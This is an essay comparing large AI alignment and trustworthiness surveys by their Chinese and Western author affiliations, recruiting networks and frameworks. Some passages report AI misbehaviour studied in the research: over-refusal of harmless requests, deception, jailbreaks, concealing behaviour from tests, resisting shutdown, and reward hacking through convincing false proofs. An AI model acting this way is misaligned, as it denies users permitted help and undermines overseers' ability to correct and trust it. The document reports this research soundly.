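# Surveys of AI alignment and trustworthiness written jointly by Chinese and Western universities

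## The main surveys and how to tell which are joint work

Surveys of AI alignment and trustworthiness are long papers that review research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how far people can rely on them. Most deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply. Since 2023, teams of dozens of researchers have written such surveys, and some teams include researchers from universities in both mainland China and the West. Readers looking for evidence of Chinese-Western cooperation can start with the list of institutions on a paper's first page. For some papers, that list is enough to tell whether the survey is joint work, but for at least one it obscures this.

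### Alignment, trustworthiness and benchmarks

In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. In one of their examples, a program learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. When testers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, playing competently but pursuing the wrong goal. They argue for studying such failures because AI systems increasingly affect society and bring serious risks, misaligned goals account for a significant part of those risks, and alignment research can reduce that part. They do not claim that it would remove the risks from other causes, such as misuse and negligence.

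Trustworthiness is a set of properties by which people judge whether they can rely on a model. *TRUSTLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names eight: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness (steady performance on noisy or unfamiliar input), privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It treats usefulness separately, and its results support that choice. Some models, including Meta's Llama2, treated harmless requests as dangerous and refused to answer. These refusals look cautious but make the model less useful.

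Alignment and trustworthiness overlap as subjects. Ji and colleagues count robustness among the aims of alignment. Conversely, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers alignment as one of nine topics, alongside privacy, hallucination (confident false statements) and the detection of machine-made content. Surveys of either subject therefore cover much of the same research, so it makes sense to compare the teams behind both.

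Surveys review and organise existing research, but some also contain new experiments, usually based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets covering six of their eight properties. They discussed the other two, transparency and accountability, without scoring them. OpenAI's GPT-4 performed best in the tests of recognising stereotypes, with an overall accuracy of only 65%. A year later, in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a successor named TrustGen, which also covers programs that turn text into images and programs that take both images and text as input.

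### Why a survey needs dozens of authors

These surveys have many authors largely because there is so much to read. Sun and colleagues reviewed 500 papers from the previous five years on the trustworthiness of language models for their January 2024 version, and Sun, Huang and colleagues gave the figure as 600 in the March update. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers 706 papers on attacks against large models and defences against them. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 900 papers in its abstract, but "over 800" in its introduction. If the reading were split evenly, each author would have about nine papers for the full-stack survey, which has 103 authors, and about fifteen for *Safety at Scale*, which has 48. The work is never split evenly, but a team of four would struggle to read this much.

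The other reason the teams give is breadth. Sun and colleagues drew on machine learning, data mining, the study of how people use computers, and cybersecurity because they found no generally accepted list of what trustworthiness includes. Huang and colleagues drew on a wider range, combining technical, ethical, legal and social perspectives in a set of guidelines. Teams also compete on coverage. Wang and colleagues compare their full-stack survey with 25 earlier ones by the stages of a model's life that each covers, from collecting data to deployment and evaluation, and only their own row has a tick in every column. This is less impressive because they chose the columns, but it shows that a new survey in a crowded field has to offer more coverage, which usually takes more people.

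Still, a small team can write a survey of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has four authors, all at institutions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They covered five of the usual properties (truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy) and kept the work small by looking only at models that write out their reasoning before answering.

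A long author list also doesn't mean that everyone on it wrote a chapter. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* marks 22 of its 52 authors as advisers and eight as major contributors. The first TrustLLM preprint (a paper posted publicly before or without peer review) marks 14 of its 67 authors as major contributors. Teams may also include well-known advisers to help a survey find readers, but this is a guess, and none of these teams gives it as a reason.

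Some readers of these surveys work outside universities. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on systems that induce false beliefs in people for the systems' own benefit. A policy brief on the United Nations University website relays advice from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board about such deception and lists the survey as a further resource. Readers like these use a survey in place of hundreds of papers they will never read, so it matters who decided what to include.

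### The main cases

A survey counts as joint if its author list includes at least one university in mainland China and at least one in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, which are treated here as Western. Universities in Hong Kong and Singapore count toward neither group. Companies and research institutes do not count as universities, which matters because several of the lists include company laboratories and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

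The table gives the seven large surveys in order of the version counted. "Led from" means the institution of the first-named author.

| Survey | Version counted | Led from | Authors | Institutions | Joint by institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, Sun and colleagues | January 2024 | Lehigh University, US | 67 | 40 | No |
| *AI Alignment*, Ji and colleagues | February 2024 (first posted 2023) | Peking University | 24 (29 in the 2025 journal version) | 5 | Yes |
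| TrustGen, Huang and colleagues | February 2025 | University of Notre Dame, US | 66 | 34 | No |
| *Full Stack Safety*, Wang and colleagues | April 2025 | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | 103 | 44 | Yes |
| *Safety at Scale*, Ma and colleagues | September 2025 (first posted February 2025) | Fudan University, Shanghai | 48 | 27 | Yes |
| *AI Deception*, Chen and colleagues | December 2025 (first posted November 2025) | Peking University (inferred) | 58 | None on the public record | Very probably |
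| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang and colleagues | February 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University, US | 52 | 22 | No |

Two of these figures are corrected counts. The full-stack survey lists 46 numbered affiliations, but New York University appears twice and one entry, "ACM Member", is a professional membership rather than an institution, which leaves 44. The public record of *AI Deception* has 59 author entries, but the name Jian Yang appears twice, so there are 58 different names.

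### Working the test through

The alignment survey is the easiest case. The February 2024 version has 24 authors. Sixteen list Peking University as their affiliation, meaning the institution printed beside their name, which is not necessarily where they are enrolled or trained. Four are at Western universities: two at Cambridge, one at Carnegie Mellon and one at the University of Southern California. Two more are at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and two, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, list no affiliation. The survey counts as joint work because it has authors at both mainland Chinese and Western universities.

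The 2025 journal version also counts as joint work. Of its 29 authors, 18 are at Peking University, five are at Western universities (the earlier three plus Oxford) and six are elsewhere. The Peking share fell from 67% in the earlier version to 62%, while the Western share stayed at about 17%.

*Safety at Scale* passes with a very different balance. In the journal version Ma, Gao and colleagues give an affiliation and a country for every author, which makes the count unusually clean:

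| Where the 48 authors of *Safety at Scale* work | Authors |
|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese universities (13 of the 16 at Fudan) | 16 |
| Universities in the US and Britain | 8 |
| Universities in Australia and New Zealand | 9 |
| Universities in Singapore | 6 |
| Universities in Hong Kong | 3 |
| Other universities, research centres and companies | 6 |

Two authors hold posts in two places, and the table counts them only at their Western university. Counted this way, the survey has 17 Western authors and slightly fewer mainland ones. More than half of the Western authors are in Australia or New Zealand, so if "the West" means only America and Europe, the survey is still joint but has twice as many mainland authors as Western ones.

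The full-stack survey easily qualifies as joint work, since its authors include researchers at 14 mainland Chinese universities, among them Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang, and 13 Western ones, including Oxford, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Los Angeles. However, it was led mainly from Singapore. Its two co-first authors, who are marked as having contributed equally, are at Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore. The two corresponding authors, who are responsible for the paper and handle correspondence about it, give contact addresses at A\*STAR, Singapore's state research agency, and at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. One of them also has a post at a mainland university in Shenzhen.

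*AI Deception* lists names and dates but no institutions in its record on the preprint server arXiv, so the verdict in the table is inferred from other papers. Seven of its authors, including the first-named, Boyuan Chen, gave Peking University as their affiliation in the alignment survey. Another author, Philip Torr, gave the University of Oxford in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, three months after *AI Deception*. Some of them may have changed jobs between papers, but many would have had to move for this survey not to be joint.

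These verdicts depend very little on which places count as Chinese or Western. Counting Hong Kong as Chinese would add two Chinese authors to the February 2024 alignment survey and three to *Safety at Scale*, but it would change no answer in the table, because the three surveys that fail have no Hong Kong institution. Dropping Australia and New Zealand from the Western side would also change no answer.

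### Where printed affiliations mislead

A paper is harder to classify when its affiliation list is accurate but leaves out where people came from. TrustLLM is the main example. Of the 40 institutions in its January 2024 preprint, the only one based in China appears to be Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company, with two of the 67 authors. It is not a university, so TrustLLM fails the test. If the rule admitted any institution in China, TrustLLM would pass because of two Microsoft employees, which seems a poor reason to call it a partnership between universities.

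Four of the 14 people marked as major contributors, Yue Huang, Siyuan Wu, Qihui Zhang and Chujie Gao, appear near the top of the author list with Lehigh University as their affiliation. According to a footnote, they were visiting students at a laboratory there. A visiting student is enrolled at one university and does research with a group at another, in person or remotely, so each of the four presumably had a home university that the January preprint does not give. The omission matters more because Huang was also one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

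If any of the four students were enrolled in China, TrustLLM had a Chinese side after all, since they did a good part of the work. The paper does not establish whether any were, and the March 2024 update makes this harder to determine. It now lists Huang at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, and the other three at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. All four still carry the footnote about visiting Lehigh, and a fifth visiting student, Yuan Li, has joined them with an affiliation at Cambridge. Sun and colleagues do not explain whether the new institutions are the students' home universities, their next posts or second visits. The two versions are 47 days apart, and classifying the students by printed affiliation would give different results depending on the version used.

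A Chinese surname does not show that a person is a Chinese citizen, and even citizenship would not show where that person was enrolled in January 2024. A paper's subject matter does not show this either. TrustLLM tested ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, but has no Chinese university among its authors. A dated record of enrolment, such as a student's own CV or a page from the home university, would settle the question. Until such a record is found for at least one of the four students, TrustLLM's own pages neither support nor rule out the claim that students enrolled in China were among its main contributors.

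TrustGen lists 34 institutions, none of them in mainland China, and those outside the West are in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The names of all four visiting students from TrustLLM appear again, three of them (Huang, Gao and Wu) as co-leaders of the project, and Huang now has a Notre Dame e-mail address. But TrustGen omits the footnote that TrustLLM had, and nothing else on its first page shows that anyone had been a visitor from elsewhere. If some of these researchers did begin at Chinese universities, TrustGen shows less trace of it than TrustLLM, even though they have a stronger claim to TrustGen as their own work.

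The test can also pass papers that involved hardly any cooperation. A single Western name on a list of a hundred would be enough. Several authors in these surveys hold posts in two places, and one professor with chairs in both Beijing and London could make a paper count as joint, though none of the surveys in the table depends on such an author. The full-stack survey has 103 authors, many of whom may never have exchanged a message, and its author list cannot show how many did.

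The author lists also overlap, so adding them up would count some people several times. Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill co-wrote four of the seven surveys: TrustLLM, TrustGen, the full-stack survey and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Philip S. Yu of the University of Illinois Chicago co-wrote three of those four. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang of Peking University both worked on the alignment survey, the full-stack survey and *AI Deception*, so these three surveys are weaker evidence of widespread ties than three with different authors would be.

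### Joint by institution and joint by people

By institution, the joint surveys are *AI Alignment*, the full-stack survey, *Safety at Scale* and, very probably, *AI Deception*. TrustLLM might be joint by people, meaning that someone enrolled at a Chinese university did a substantial share of the work under a Western affiliation. Its footnote about visiting students is a good reason to check. TrustGen has a weaker claim, because even if its leaders once studied in China, that would not make any Chinese university a partner in 2025. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* is joint in neither sense, as far as its first page shows. It is a useful comparison because its team of 52 comes from 22 institutions, none of them in mainland China, which shows that a large survey is not necessarily a joint one.

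A survey that is joint by institution shows that researchers at universities on both sides publicly put their names and their employers' names to the same text. It does not show that the universities had an agreement or shared money, and it reveals little about who was in charge. The first names on the author list help show who led the work. In the February 2024 alignment survey, the four co-first authors and the corresponding author are all at Peking University. In *Safety at Scale*, the first ten authors are at Fudan, as are the two who give e-mail addresses. The leaders of the full-stack survey are in Singapore and Hong Kong. None of these three joint surveys has a Western university in a leading position.

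None of the three surveys led from American universities lists a mainland Chinese university, whereas Western researchers joined surveys organised in China or Singapore. The pattern is suggestive, but these seven papers are a selection of prominent cases and too few to establish a rule.

If a student at a Chinese university did much of the work on an American-led survey, the student and the American laboratory have a working tie, quite possibly a closer one than most of the people on a hundred-name author list have with each other. The student's home university may have had no part in the project. Such ties are also easy to miss later, because the student graduates or moves and the next paper carries a new affiliation. Counting institutions therefore tends to miss cooperation through students, and it can give a good deal of weight to an institution whose only link to a survey is a name on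 the author list.

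## Recruiting authors through students, alumni and intermediaries

At least two of the four visiting students on TrustLLM were undergraduates at a Chinese university when the preprint came out in January 2024. Huang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a cybersecurity degree at Sichuan University from 2020 to 2024. Gao lists a software engineering degree there, begun in 2021 and due to end in 2026. Both were main contributors, so TrustLLM counts as joint when judged by the people who wrote it, though not by the institutions it lists. It is still unknown where Siyuan Wu and Qihui Zhang were studying. Huang's CV also explains why the March 2024 update changed Huang's affiliation from Lehigh to Notre Dame. Huang started a doctorate at Notre Dame later that year, so the update listed Huang's next university and again left out Sichuan.

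Pages like these rarely record invitations, and no public record of one has turned up for any author of TrustLLM or the Peking University alignment survey. The best available evidence is therefore who already knew whom. Below, a tie is documented if a paper, CV or biography records it, such as a joint paper or a shared laboratory. It is likely if two people had an employer, university or contact in common but nothing shows them working together, and unknown otherwise. Even a documented tie doesn't show who contacted whom.

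### Visiting students at Lehigh

Lichao Sun, an assistant professor at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, led TrustLLM from the LAIR Lab. Sun recruits through an open notice on a personal page, inviting prospective doctoral students, undergraduates and visiting students to e-mail a CV. LAIR Lab posted nearly the same notice in March 2026. A student in Chengdu could therefore apply without an introduction, though it is unknown whether Huang or Gao did. Sun's degrees are all from American universities, so the connection to Sichuan is not through a university Sun attended.

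Huang was working with Sun before TrustLLM. They co-wrote *MetaTool*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell when to use an outside tool, and which one. Xingfu Li, another visiting student at the laboratory, lists all its authors on a personal page. They include Wu, Zhang and Yixin Liu, all main contributors to TrustLLM, and Yuan Li, the fifth visiting student in TrustLLM's March update. (The page lists two different universities for Xingfu Li, so it is poor evidence of where Xingfu Li studied.) A conference accepted *MetaTool* on 15 January 2024, and peer review usually takes months, so the group must have written it in 2023. Most of the Lehigh team had therefore already built a benchmark together before TrustLLM.

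Gao did not co-author *MetaTool* and joined the laboratory only in October 2023. Gao probably heard of the post through Huang, who was at the same university and already working with Sun, but neither Gao nor Huang mentions this.

Neither student describes the post in much detail. Gao calls it a research internship under Sun's guidance, held alongside the degree at Sichuan. Huang's CV lists a second research internship in 2023 and 2024, with Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group in Beijing. Huang probably did at least part of the work remotely, since the degree was in Chengdu, the internship in Beijing and the visiting post in Pennsylvania, all at around the same time. Remote work would also help explain how Gao went from new intern to main contributor on a 67-author paper in about three months, because a student who needs no visa or housing can start almost at once.

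It is not known who, if anyone, paid for these posts. Sun won an early-career grant from the US National Science Foundation in June 2023, but nothing connects it to the visitors. Among other American laboratories, one at the University of Florida takes undergraduates as unpaid volunteers, remotely or in person, and may make them authors if they contribute enough. A Notre Dame laboratory took two undergraduates, from different Chinese universities, through a summer programme from June to August 2024, and both went on to doctorates in the US, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Visiting Students* page. Neither laboratory's terms are evidence of Lehigh's, but they suggest that a student in such a post can hope to be named on a paper and have a better chance of entering a doctoral programme.

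Hosting visitors gives the laboratory more people to do the work. Six of TrustLLM's 14 main contributors gave Lehigh as their affiliation, and four of those six were the visitors. The other two were Sun and Yixin Liu, from Sun's own group. Huang was also a corresponding author, while still in the final year of a bachelor's degree.

Building a team this way is quick and probably takes little effort, but it draws on a narrow group. At least two of the four students came from one university, and all four depended on one professor. It also gave the Chinese universities very little part in the project. Huang had ties to both Sichuan and Tsinghua, yet TrustLLM lists no supervisor from either as an author.

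### The Peking University laboratory and its contacts abroad

The alignment survey was able to recruit enough students from Peking University. Its corresponding author, Yaodong Yang, is an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Berggruen Institute's biography, *Yaodong Yang*. Jiaming Ji, the first-listed author, is one of Yang's doctoral students. Tianyi Qiu, another of the four co-first authors, co-led the writing, according to *Tianyi Alex*, a profile on Manifund, a fundraising site for researchers.

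Much of this core was very junior. Hantao Lou, the fifth-named author, began a bachelor's degree at Peking University in 2022 and was in about the second year when the survey came out. Boyuan Chen, also a co-first author, was an undergraduate too. TrustLLM and the alignment survey both relied on undergraduates for main roles.

The February 2024 version has eight authors from outside Peking University. dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists all eight for the 2023 version, so Yang's group had recruited them before the survey first appeared. Lukas Vierling of Oxford joined between February 2024 and the 2025 journal version. The table gives each of the nine authors' closest tie to someone on the team or to Peking University.

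| Author | Closest tie | Status of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Zhonghao He, Cambridge | Affiliate of Concordia AI, where two other authors worked, from October 2022 | Documented |
| Yawen Duan, Cambridge | Wrote a 2023 paper with Zhonghao He | Documented |
| Stephen McAleer, Carnegie Mellon | Wrote a 2021 paper with Yaodong Yang | Documented |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | Heads the organisation to which Zhonghao He was affiliated | Documented |
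| Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Studied and worked at Peking University, in another field | Documented |
| Aidan O'Gara, Southern California | Worked for the same American organisation as Zhonghao He | Likely |
| Yike Guo, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Host to Jiaming Ji as a visiting scholar, dates unknown | Likely before the survey |
| Jie Fu, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as did Yang, dates unknown | Likely |
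| Lukas Vierling, Oxford | None known | Unknown |

Zhonghao He appears in this table more than anyone else and gives the fullest account of joining. In a November CV, Zhonghao He (2024) lists the survey under "David Krueger & Yaodong Yang's Labs", with work split between Beijing and Cambridge from August to November 2023. David Krueger was an AI safety researcher at Cambridge, and Zhonghao He had worked in a safety laboratory there since December 2022. The task was to write an overview of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. By this account, the Western side of the tie included a laboratory as well as a student. Krueger is not an author of the survey, but Ji and colleagues thank Krueger for feedback.

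In the next version of the CV, two months later, Zhonghao He (2025) lists the survey under the Peking University AI Alignment Lab alone and drops Krueger's name. Zhonghao He's online version, *cv*, also moves the dates a month earlier, to July to October 2023, and names Yang, Ji and Qiu as collaborators. The tie to Krueger is documented, but it is unclear whether Krueger helped recruit anyone, or whether Krueger's laboratory helped arrange the work or was simply where one of the writers happened to be.

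The two Cambridge authors, Zhonghao He and Yawen Duan, had both contributed to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a safety paper that appeared in February 2023, about half a year before the survey. Krueger was also an author of that paper. Duan had a master's degree in machine learning from Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's biography *Yawen Duan*. The bibliography page *Yawen Duan* lists other safety papers from 2023, including one on strategies that beat superhuman Go programs. This background made Duan a sensible person to ask, but it is unknown whether Zhonghao He did so.

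Zhonghao He, whose affiliation is Cambridge, also studied in China. After taking a first degree at Shantou University, in southern China, between 2014 and 2019, Zhonghao He went to Cambridge in 2022 on a full scholarship from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Unlike Huang and Gao, Zhonghao He had already left the Chinese university, and so belongs on the Western side of the survey.

Stephen McAleer's link to Yang is older than any of these. They co-wrote *Neural Auto-Curricula*, a 2021 paper on how AI systems can learn two-player games by working out which opponents to train against. That subject doesn't explain why McAleer joined a survey of alignment, so Yang probably asked him because they had written a paper together, but there is no known account of this.

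Aidan O'Gara could have been recruited through either of two connections, each likely at best. Zhonghao He was a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, in June and July 2023, immediately before starting on the survey. O'Gara did research for the same centre, according to his Longview staff biography, *Aidan O’Gara*, and was helping to write its newsletter in May 2023, so the two may well have overlapped. O'Gara also did research at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Brian Tse of Concordia AI was a policy affiliate. Many people in this small field share contacts, so an overlap of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks.

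Yang's group was about as quick as Sun's. Judging by Zhonghao He's dates, outsiders were at work three or four months before the survey appeared at the end of October 2023. But the group recruited far fewer people, and at least one of them joined with a specific task. The survey also depended less on a single person. Yang had the students and the tie to McAleer, while Zhonghao He had documented or likely ties to four of the other outsiders (Duan, O'Gara, Tse and Ng). Without him, Yang's group would have needed another way to reach most of the survey's authors at Western universities, and there is no sign that it had one.

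### Concordia AI as an intermediary

Tse and Ng, the two authors who gave no affiliation in the survey, are from Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes it as a social enterprise in Beijing that advises on AI safety, supports people working on safety in China and promotes international cooperation. It takes no money from governments or political groups. Concordia may have introduced a Peking University laboratory to researchers abroad, since doing so would fit its purpose, but this is an assumption.

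The staff had the contacts. In the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, an interview with Tse and Ng, the host introduces Tse as the founder and chief executive, a graduate of the University of Hong Kong with the GovAI post already mentioned. Ng has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University. Before Concordia, Ng worked with Wang Jisi at Peking University's institute for international and strategic studies, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. This documents a tie to the university but not to Yang's laboratory, and a scholar of international relations might never meet anyone from an artificial intelligence institute on the same campus.

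Two other outside authors also had ties to Concordia, which appears in the CVs as Concordia Consulting. Zhonghao He had been a remote affiliate since October 2022 and had worked there on a Chinese version of a review of AI alignment, a subject close to the survey's. Duan later became Concordia's research manager for AI safety, though the start date is unknown and may fall after the survey. In total, half of the eight outside authors had a tie to Concordia at some point, and the survey's first page does not mention any of these ties.

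In February 2022, a Concordia analyst gave a talk that drew attention to an article on the risks of very advanced AI. The article was co-written by Gao Wen, the survey's last-named author, who is listed there as Wen Gao. The talk was for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme where Zhonghao He was a research fellow until that month. This may be how Zhonghao He and Concordia came into contact. The talk also shows that Concordia's staff knew the work of Gao, one of the survey's senior authors, about 20 months before the survey appeared, but not that they knew Gao personally.

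Concordia is a documented source of authors, but none of this shows that it introduced one author to another. It may have brought Yang's group together with the Cambridge researchers. It is just as possible that Zhonghao He, who already worked with Krueger and with Concordia, made the introductions personally, or that Yang's students approached Tse and Ng for help with the survey's pages on international governance, which is Ng's field.

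In *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter published after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Concordia AI reported as one of its main items that "Chinese research groups" had published three new surveys of alignment. The Peking University survey was very probably one of them. If so, Concordia AI described it as Chinese work, even though the organisation is devoted to international cooperation and two of its own people are on the author list.

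Zhonghao He documents one case of deliberate recruiting. As an organiser for the Stanford initiative from April 2022, he set up a programme described in the CVs as the initiative's first on AI safety in China. Working with the funders Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, the programme recruited seven people in China with scientific or technical training to do safety research. Four of them submitted a paper to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Unlike Concordia's supposed brokering, the programme has a named organiser, named funders and a count of recruits, but none of the seven recruits is named, so the programme cannot be tied to the survey.

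An intermediary can save a laboratory months of finding and vetting contacts, and Concordia could also offer policy knowledge that a machine learning group in Beijing or Cambridge was unlikely to have. The risk is that the laboratory's contacts depend on the intermediary. Three of the survey's authors had Concordia roles at the time or just before, and if the organisation had closed or changed direction, Yang's group might have lost touch with several outsiders at once. With so few people involved, it is also very hard to separate Concordia's contribution from Zhonghao He's.

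### How TrustLLM gathered its senior academics

TrustLLM had more authors to recruit. Besides the 14 main contributors, Sun and colleagues list 53 authors, mostly professors and company researchers. These 53 are in nearly alphabetical order by first name, so the order doesn't show who joined early. The best clues are Sun's career, as described on Sun's page, and the affiliations of the other main contributors.

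| Tie to Sun or to another main contributor | Authors | Status of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Sun's doctorate | Philip S. Yu | Documented |
| Wrote *MetaTool* with Sun and the students | Neil Zhenqiang Gong | Documented |
| Worked at Lehigh | Lifang He | Likely |
| Worked at companies where Sun had been an intern (Microsoft, Salesforce, Samsung) | Chunyuan Li, Jianfeng Gao, Caiming Xiong, Ran Xu, Xun Chen | Likely |
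| Worked at institutions where Sun gave talks in 2023 | Meng Jiang, Xiangliang Zhang, Yanfang Ye, Xiang Li, Marinka Zitnik, Xuyu Wang | Likely |
| Worked at the same university as a main contributor from outside Lehigh | Kai Shu, Shuiwang Ji, Tianming Liu, James Zou, John Mitchell | Likely |
| None known | The other 34 | Unknown |

About a third of the 53 had some visible connection, but only two were connected to Sun personally. The others worked at institutions that Sun had links to, and some of these links are much better evidence than others. Microsoft Research is so large that an internship there hardly suggests acquaintance with two particular people. The evidence is stronger for Xiang Li, the paper's only author from Massachusetts General Hospital, where Sun spoke in April 2023. Sun also spoke that month at what is probably Florida International University (Sun's page garbles the name),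 whose only author on the paper is Xuyu Wang.

Sun lists internships at five companies, and TrustLLM has authors from three of them but none from Amazon or LinkedIn. Sun also lists five talks in 2023, and three of the hosts have authors on the paper. This overlap seems too high for pure chance, though any large team would draw on the same limited pool of American institutions with strong machine learning groups. It is also unclear whether the talks led to the collaboration or followed from it. Sun spoke at Notre Dame in November 2023, only two months before the preprint, and the three Notre Dame professors may have invited Sun because they were already working together.

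Some senior authors probably joined through their own students or junior colleagues. Five of the eight main contributors outside Lehigh worked at the same institution as at least one of the 53. For example, Haoran Wang and Kai Shu were both at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and Xiner Li and Shuiwang Ji were both at Texas A&M. A student who does much of the work on a paper will often bring in a supervisor, or the supervisor may have volunteered the student. TrustLLM's first page doesn't show who supervised whom, so these ties are likely at best.

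Colleagues may also have recruited one another. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the University of Southern California and Notre Dame each have three of the 53 authors. These universities have large departments, so Sun could have written to all twelve people separately, but it would have taken much less effort if professors who agreed to join had suggested their colleagues.

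This kind of recruiting can be very fast, because an adviser can join after most of the work is done. It also gave TrustLLM a far broader range of authors than the alignment survey. This breadth fits the paper's abstract, which calls for an alliance of industry, universities and open-source developers. But nearly every visible connection among the 53 authors is through Sun or one of a few junior researchers, so they do not necessarily know one another.

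None of the ties in the table is with a university in China. Sun's teachers, employers and hosts were all American or worked for companies in America. A professor at Columbia or Yale could have joined TrustLLM through Sun without any contact with people in Chengdu, except perhaps an e-mail exchange with Huang.

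## Agreeing on a common framework

Once a survey team has formed, it needs headings to organize several hundred papers. These headings largely shape how readers picture the field. For example, a study of chatbots that flatter their users could go under honesty, training methods or weak human oversight, and readers would draw a different lesson from each placement.

As their papers present it, the two main teams took opposite approaches. Ji and colleagues began with what an aligned system should be like, then sorted the research by how it helps produce one. Sun and colleagues looked for recurring themes in existing papers.

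### The four objectives of the alignment survey

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that alignment has no universally accepted definition. Even "human intentions" is unclear, since the human could be one user or all of humanity, and the intention could be a literal order, an underlying wish or a preference that shows only in behaviour. They avoid this problem by naming four characteristics an aligned system should have, abbreviated RICE.

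| Objective | What it requires | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system keeps working, and keeps the right goal, in unusual conditions and under attack | A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") gets harmful help out of a chatbot |
| Interpretability | People can understand how the system reaches its decisions, and its reasoning is truthful | A system passes its tests by concealing what it is doing |
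| Controllability | People can direct the system, correct it and shut it down | A system resists shutdown |
| Ethicality | The system respects moral standards and social norms | A system treats some groups of people worse than others |

Under one popular standard that predates RICE, a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ji and colleagues say that RICE adds controllability and robustness. Controllability is the more important addition, because an assistant could be helpful, honest and harmless in every test and still be impossible to correct when it went wrong. However, RICE has no separate heading for helpfulness.

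A grid in the survey shows which objectives each line of research serves. Adversarial training, which exposes a system to hostile inputs while it is learning, mainly serves robustness and secondarily controllability. Every kind of governance gets full marks for all four objectives, so the grid is almost no help there.

### Forward and backward alignment

The survey's chapters are divided differently, between training a system and checking it. Ji and colleagues use "forward alignment" for training a system to meet a set of requirements. "Backward alignment" means checking whether the trained system meets them, making rules for its development and use, and revising the requirements afterwards. The requirements are meant to be concrete, specifying, for instance, which kinds of robustness the designers want, in which settings, and how to measure them.

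Forward alignment has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. In learning from feedback, people or other AI systems judge what the system does, and training adjusts it accordingly. The feedback can be a correct answer, a score, an expert's demonstration or a comparison between outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for chatbots, uses comparisons. People choose the best of two or more answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

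Comparisons are easy to make, but they leave out how much better one option is. Ji and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learned only from them would learn to choose A, even though B is worth more on average (0.4 × 10 = 4). Another problem is scalable oversight, which is how to give good feedback on work too difficult for people to judge.

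Distribution shift means that the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training, so its good behaviour may not carry over. The CoinRun program's skill carried over when the coin moved, but its goal did not. A system can also cause the shift itself, as when a recommendation program changes its users' tastes. Researchers can respond by changing the training method or by training on a wider range of situations.

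Backward alignment also has two parts, assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system through safety tests, checks against human values, tools for examining its inner workings, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Governance means that governments, AI companies or third parties such as auditors make and enforce rules. Ji and colleagues include governance because no test covers everything that happens in the real world.

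The two halves form a cycle in which backward alignment produces new requirements and the next round of training is designed to meet them. The word "backward" is slightly misleading, since the survey recommends evaluation and governance before and during training as well as after it.

Many researchers already divided alignment into an outer problem, making the goal that designers give a system match what they want, and an inner problem, making the system actually pursue that goal. Ji and colleagues say that learning from feedback roughly corresponds to the outer problem and distribution shift to the inner one. They prefer their own terms because people have understood the older ones in different ways, and because each part of the cycle corresponds to work done at a particular stage. The cycle also includes the work of auditors and regulators, which doesn't fit either of the older categories.

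### Reward hacking through the whole cycle

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Ji and colleagues give the example of a system that must prove or refute mathematical statements. A clever false proof can fool the person judging it. They use the example to show the limits of simple feedback, but it also applies to the rest of their cycle.

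The designers start by requiring the system to produce sound proofs. While the system learns from feedback, an evaluator accepts or rejects each proof. The evaluator accepts some false proofs because they are convincing, so the reward model learns to score convincing proofs highly, and the system learns to write them. The survey suggests richer feedback, such as written comments, because a yes or no carries little information about what the evaluator wanted.

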